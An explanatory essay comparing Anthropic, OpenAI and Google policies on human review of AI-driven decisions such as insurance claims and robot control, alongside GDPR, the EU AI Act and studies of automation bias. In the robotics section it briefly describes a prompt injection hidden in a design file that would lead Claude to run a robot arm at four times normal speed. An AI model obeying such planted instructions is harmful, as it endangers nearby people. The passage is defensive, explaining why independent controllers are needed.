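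The 2026 Anthropic policy has an exception for some decisions that are entirely in the person's favor: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting access to a healthcare program, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Where the law allows, a company can act on a recommendation to do one of these things before anyone has reviewed it.

Suppose a burst pipe ruins a customer's sofa and rug, and she claims $2,700. The insurer uses Claude to review the plumber's report, photographs and receipts.

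1. Claude recommends paying the full $2,700. The insurer can send the money immediately.
2. Claude recommends paying $1,900 because the sofa already looked worn. A qualified claims handler must review this before the insurer pays, and must be able to restore the missing $800.
3. Claude recommends refusing the claim because the pipe had been leaking slowly for months, which her policy excludes. The claims handler must review this as well, and has to know enough about water damage to tell a slow leak from a sudden one.

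In the second and third cases, the insurer must tell her that it used AI. It should probably tell her in the first case too, because the exception removes only the requirement for review. Anthropic specifies that a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't count as "wholly favorable," so an insurer can't avoid review by approving only $5 of a claim.

Another exclusion might still exempt a partial payment from review if it follows a fixed formula that leaves the model no judgment about the individual. For example, if the insurer deducts 10% for each year since the purchase and the receipt shows the date, the software only has to do the arithmetic. But the claims handler must check the result if Claude has to guess the sofa's age from a photograph, because that requires judgment.

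The same claim gets different treatment from other providers, because only some of their rules depend on whether the outcome is bad for her.

| Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in full | No prior review | Human review, if read literally | Probably no supervision required |
| Partly paid | Qualified person reviews first | Human review | Supervision if the reduction does material harm |
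| Denied | Qualified person reviews first | Human review | Supervision |

Anthropic's exception seems sensible. If an insurer's staff spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 claims, they need about 167 hours. If the insurer pays 700 of those claims automatically, the same staff can spend about 33 minutes on each of the other 300 in the same time. The insurer bears most of the cost if Claude pays a claim it should have refused, so it has a good reason to check the system's accuracy even if Anthropic doesn't require it.

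The exception can still produce unfair results. For example, Claude might be less likely to recommend full payment when a claimant writes poor English. Even if a person later corrected every one of those recommendations, these claimants would wait three weeks for money that others received the same afternoon. The insurer would find the pattern only by comparing groups of claims, which Anthropic's review rule doesn't require.

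Anthropic doesn't extend the exception to approving a loan, hiring someone or accepting a tenant, and gives no reason in its policy. A likely reason is that these decisions can also harm people. A borrower may be unable to repay the loan, and a landlord who accepts one tenant has usually turned down several others.

### Machines that act without approval

Anthropic's rule for physical equipment applies when hardware acts on Claude's output without a person approving the action. It covers six kinds of dangerous activity: moving through spaces where people may be present, applying force, controlling hazardous energy or materials, acting on the human body, controlling safety systems, and running industrial processes. Anthropic added the rule after a year in which Claude took on "longer, more independent work."

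Suppose the furniture shop has a workshop where a robot arm sands tabletops, and Claude decides how the arm moves. If a qualified employee checks each planned movement before the arm carries it out, the special requirements don't apply. If the arm starts on its own, the shop needs three things:

- a qualified person who can observe the arm and stop it at any time
- equipment that stops or holds a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Claude fails
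- limits on things such as speed, force and reach that the arm or a separate controller enforces

The limits have to be independent of the model because the model might be wrong or under attack. If someone hides an instruction in a design file telling Claude to run the arm at four times its normal speed, Claude might follow it, but the controller would still block the command. A sandbox protects a programmer's computer in much the same way.

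For a fast machine, the limits probably matter more than the person. An arm can hit someone in a fraction of a second, before the employee can reach the button. The employee is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as an arm gradually sanding through the tabletop. Anthropic requires someone "able to observe" the equipment, which doesn't clearly mean watching it continuously, and it sets no maximum number of machines per person, so one employee with a screen showing 30 arms might comply.

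The option to "hold a safe state" is useful because stopping isn't always safe. A drone that cuts its motors can fall on people below, and a pump that stops delivering a drug can harm the patient. The manufacturer has to work out the safe state for each device. Anthropic's requirements don't replace the laws on aircraft, medical devices or workplace safety.

Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience, such as lamps dimming at the wrong moment. An agent can operate these devices without anyone standing by. Laboratory equipment is also exempt if it handles harmless materials inside an enclosed instrument.

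This rule restricts Claude but also lets it control dangerous movements without a person approving each one. Anthropic requires a person to review every refused claim, but here it requires only supervision, presumably because a robot arm would be useless if someone had to approve each movement.

### Uses that human review cannot make acceptable

Providers ban some uses even with human review because they object to the activity itself. OpenAI bans political campaigning, and its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lists "individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them" among the prohibited uses.

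OpenAI allows a candidate to use ChatGPT to help draft a speech she will give herself, or to summarize polling for her staff. She may not use it to write one version of a campaign email for retired nurses and another for young parents, even if a volunteer reads both before sending them. OpenAI also prohibits using its models to decide which voters should get which message.

OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This concern is mostly about volume and targeting, which a reviewer does little to limit. The volunteer could confirm that both emails were accurate and polite, but the campaign would still be sending thousands of voters messages that a model had tailored to them. The rule resembles OpenAI's 2021 ban on tweet generators.

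Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its campaign rules. It banned campaigning in 2024, then narrowed the ban in 2025 after users complained that it interfered with legitimate political writing and research. In November 2026 it dropped the remaining ban on personalized vote targeting, as Rijo reports. It still bans voter deception and automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. A campaign could now presumably use Claude for the two emails if they were truthful, and Anthropic's high-risk rules wouldn't require anyone to read them first.

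Anthropic is the stricter company on criminal justice. It prohibits using Claude to "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release. Its 2024 policy prohibited making such determinations, with parole and sentencing as examples. Now that the policy includes "suggest", a parole board would violate it even by treating Claude's answer as a recommendation and voting on it. OpenAI can approve law enforcement uses and requires human judgment over high-stakes decisions, as it does for national security.

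### What the law requires

A rejected job applicant can't enforce an AI provider's usage policy. She has no contract with the provider and may not know which one the employer used. Some laws, however, give her rights of her own.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 25, 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law authorizes it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

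Anthropic requires a claims handler to examine the refusal before the insurer sends it, whereas an insurer relying on one of those exceptions could refuse automatically and provide human review afterward if the customer asked. Many people don't ask, so review beforehand protects more of them. But the legal right gives customers who object a chance to explain what happened.

Organizations used to argue that Article 22 didn't apply because an employee formally made the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Having a bank employee make the final decision is therefore a weak defense if the employee nearly always follows the score.

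The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's rules by allowing significant decisions to be fully automated in more cases, provided people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

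These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, providers' own rules on review will have been in force for years before the Act's equivalent duties apply.

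The Act's list is also narrower than the providers' lists. In insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't cover the customer's claim for her sofa, so Anthropic's policy requires more human involvement in her case than the Act does, though she can't enforce Anthropic's policy in court.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All these rules depend on a reviewer noticing when the model is wrong. In several experiments, researchers deliberately gave people bad advice to test whether they would notice.

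Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were correct only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

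Explanations of a model's output may not help much. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly on their own. A reasonably good model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model recovered only about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance.

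A hiring experiment produced similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the AI strongly favored one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't professional recruiters and no real jobs were at stake, so the figure may not apply to actual hiring.

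If Claude is wrong about 30 of the insurer's 300 contested claims, claims handlers who do as well as the inexperienced radiologists will correct about 6 of the mistakes, and those who do as well as the most experienced radiologists will correct about 14. The comparison is inexact, partly because claims handlers can phone the customer, while the radiologists couldn't phone their patients. Still, more than half of the mistakes could plausibly remain after a qualified person has reviewed the claims.

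In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight those policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse by letting an agency adopt a poor system and then blame the employee who failed to correct it. He wanted agencies to show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

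Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. More encouragingly, the combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI. This supports Anthropic's insistence on a qualified reviewer, at least for now. It also suggests that review will become less useful for accuracy as models become better than the people checking them.

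In a Swedish trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with a system in which AI sorted about 40,000 women by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. AI-supported screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary screening, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial didn't measure how often they corrected the AI, but it suggests that concentrating people's attention on difficult cases can work. That is also the best argument for letting an insurer pay easy claims automatically.

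Somebody who loses her home may reasonably want a person to have considered her case and to answer for the result, even if a model would have made slightly fewer mistakes. Anthropic requires the reviewer to remain responsible for the decision. That requirement has some value if the reviewer had the time and authority to disagree with the model, but it is unfair to her if she had only 40 seconds to review the case.

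An organization can test its reviewers by planting errors for them to catch. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether security staff notice them, and an insurer could add invented claims with wrong AI recommendations to its claims handlers' work. If the handlers overturned only 20% of those recommendations, the insurer would know that it needed to give them fewer cases or better training. OpenAI and Anthropic require review for high-stakes decisions, but neither company's usage policy requires customers to measure whether the review works.
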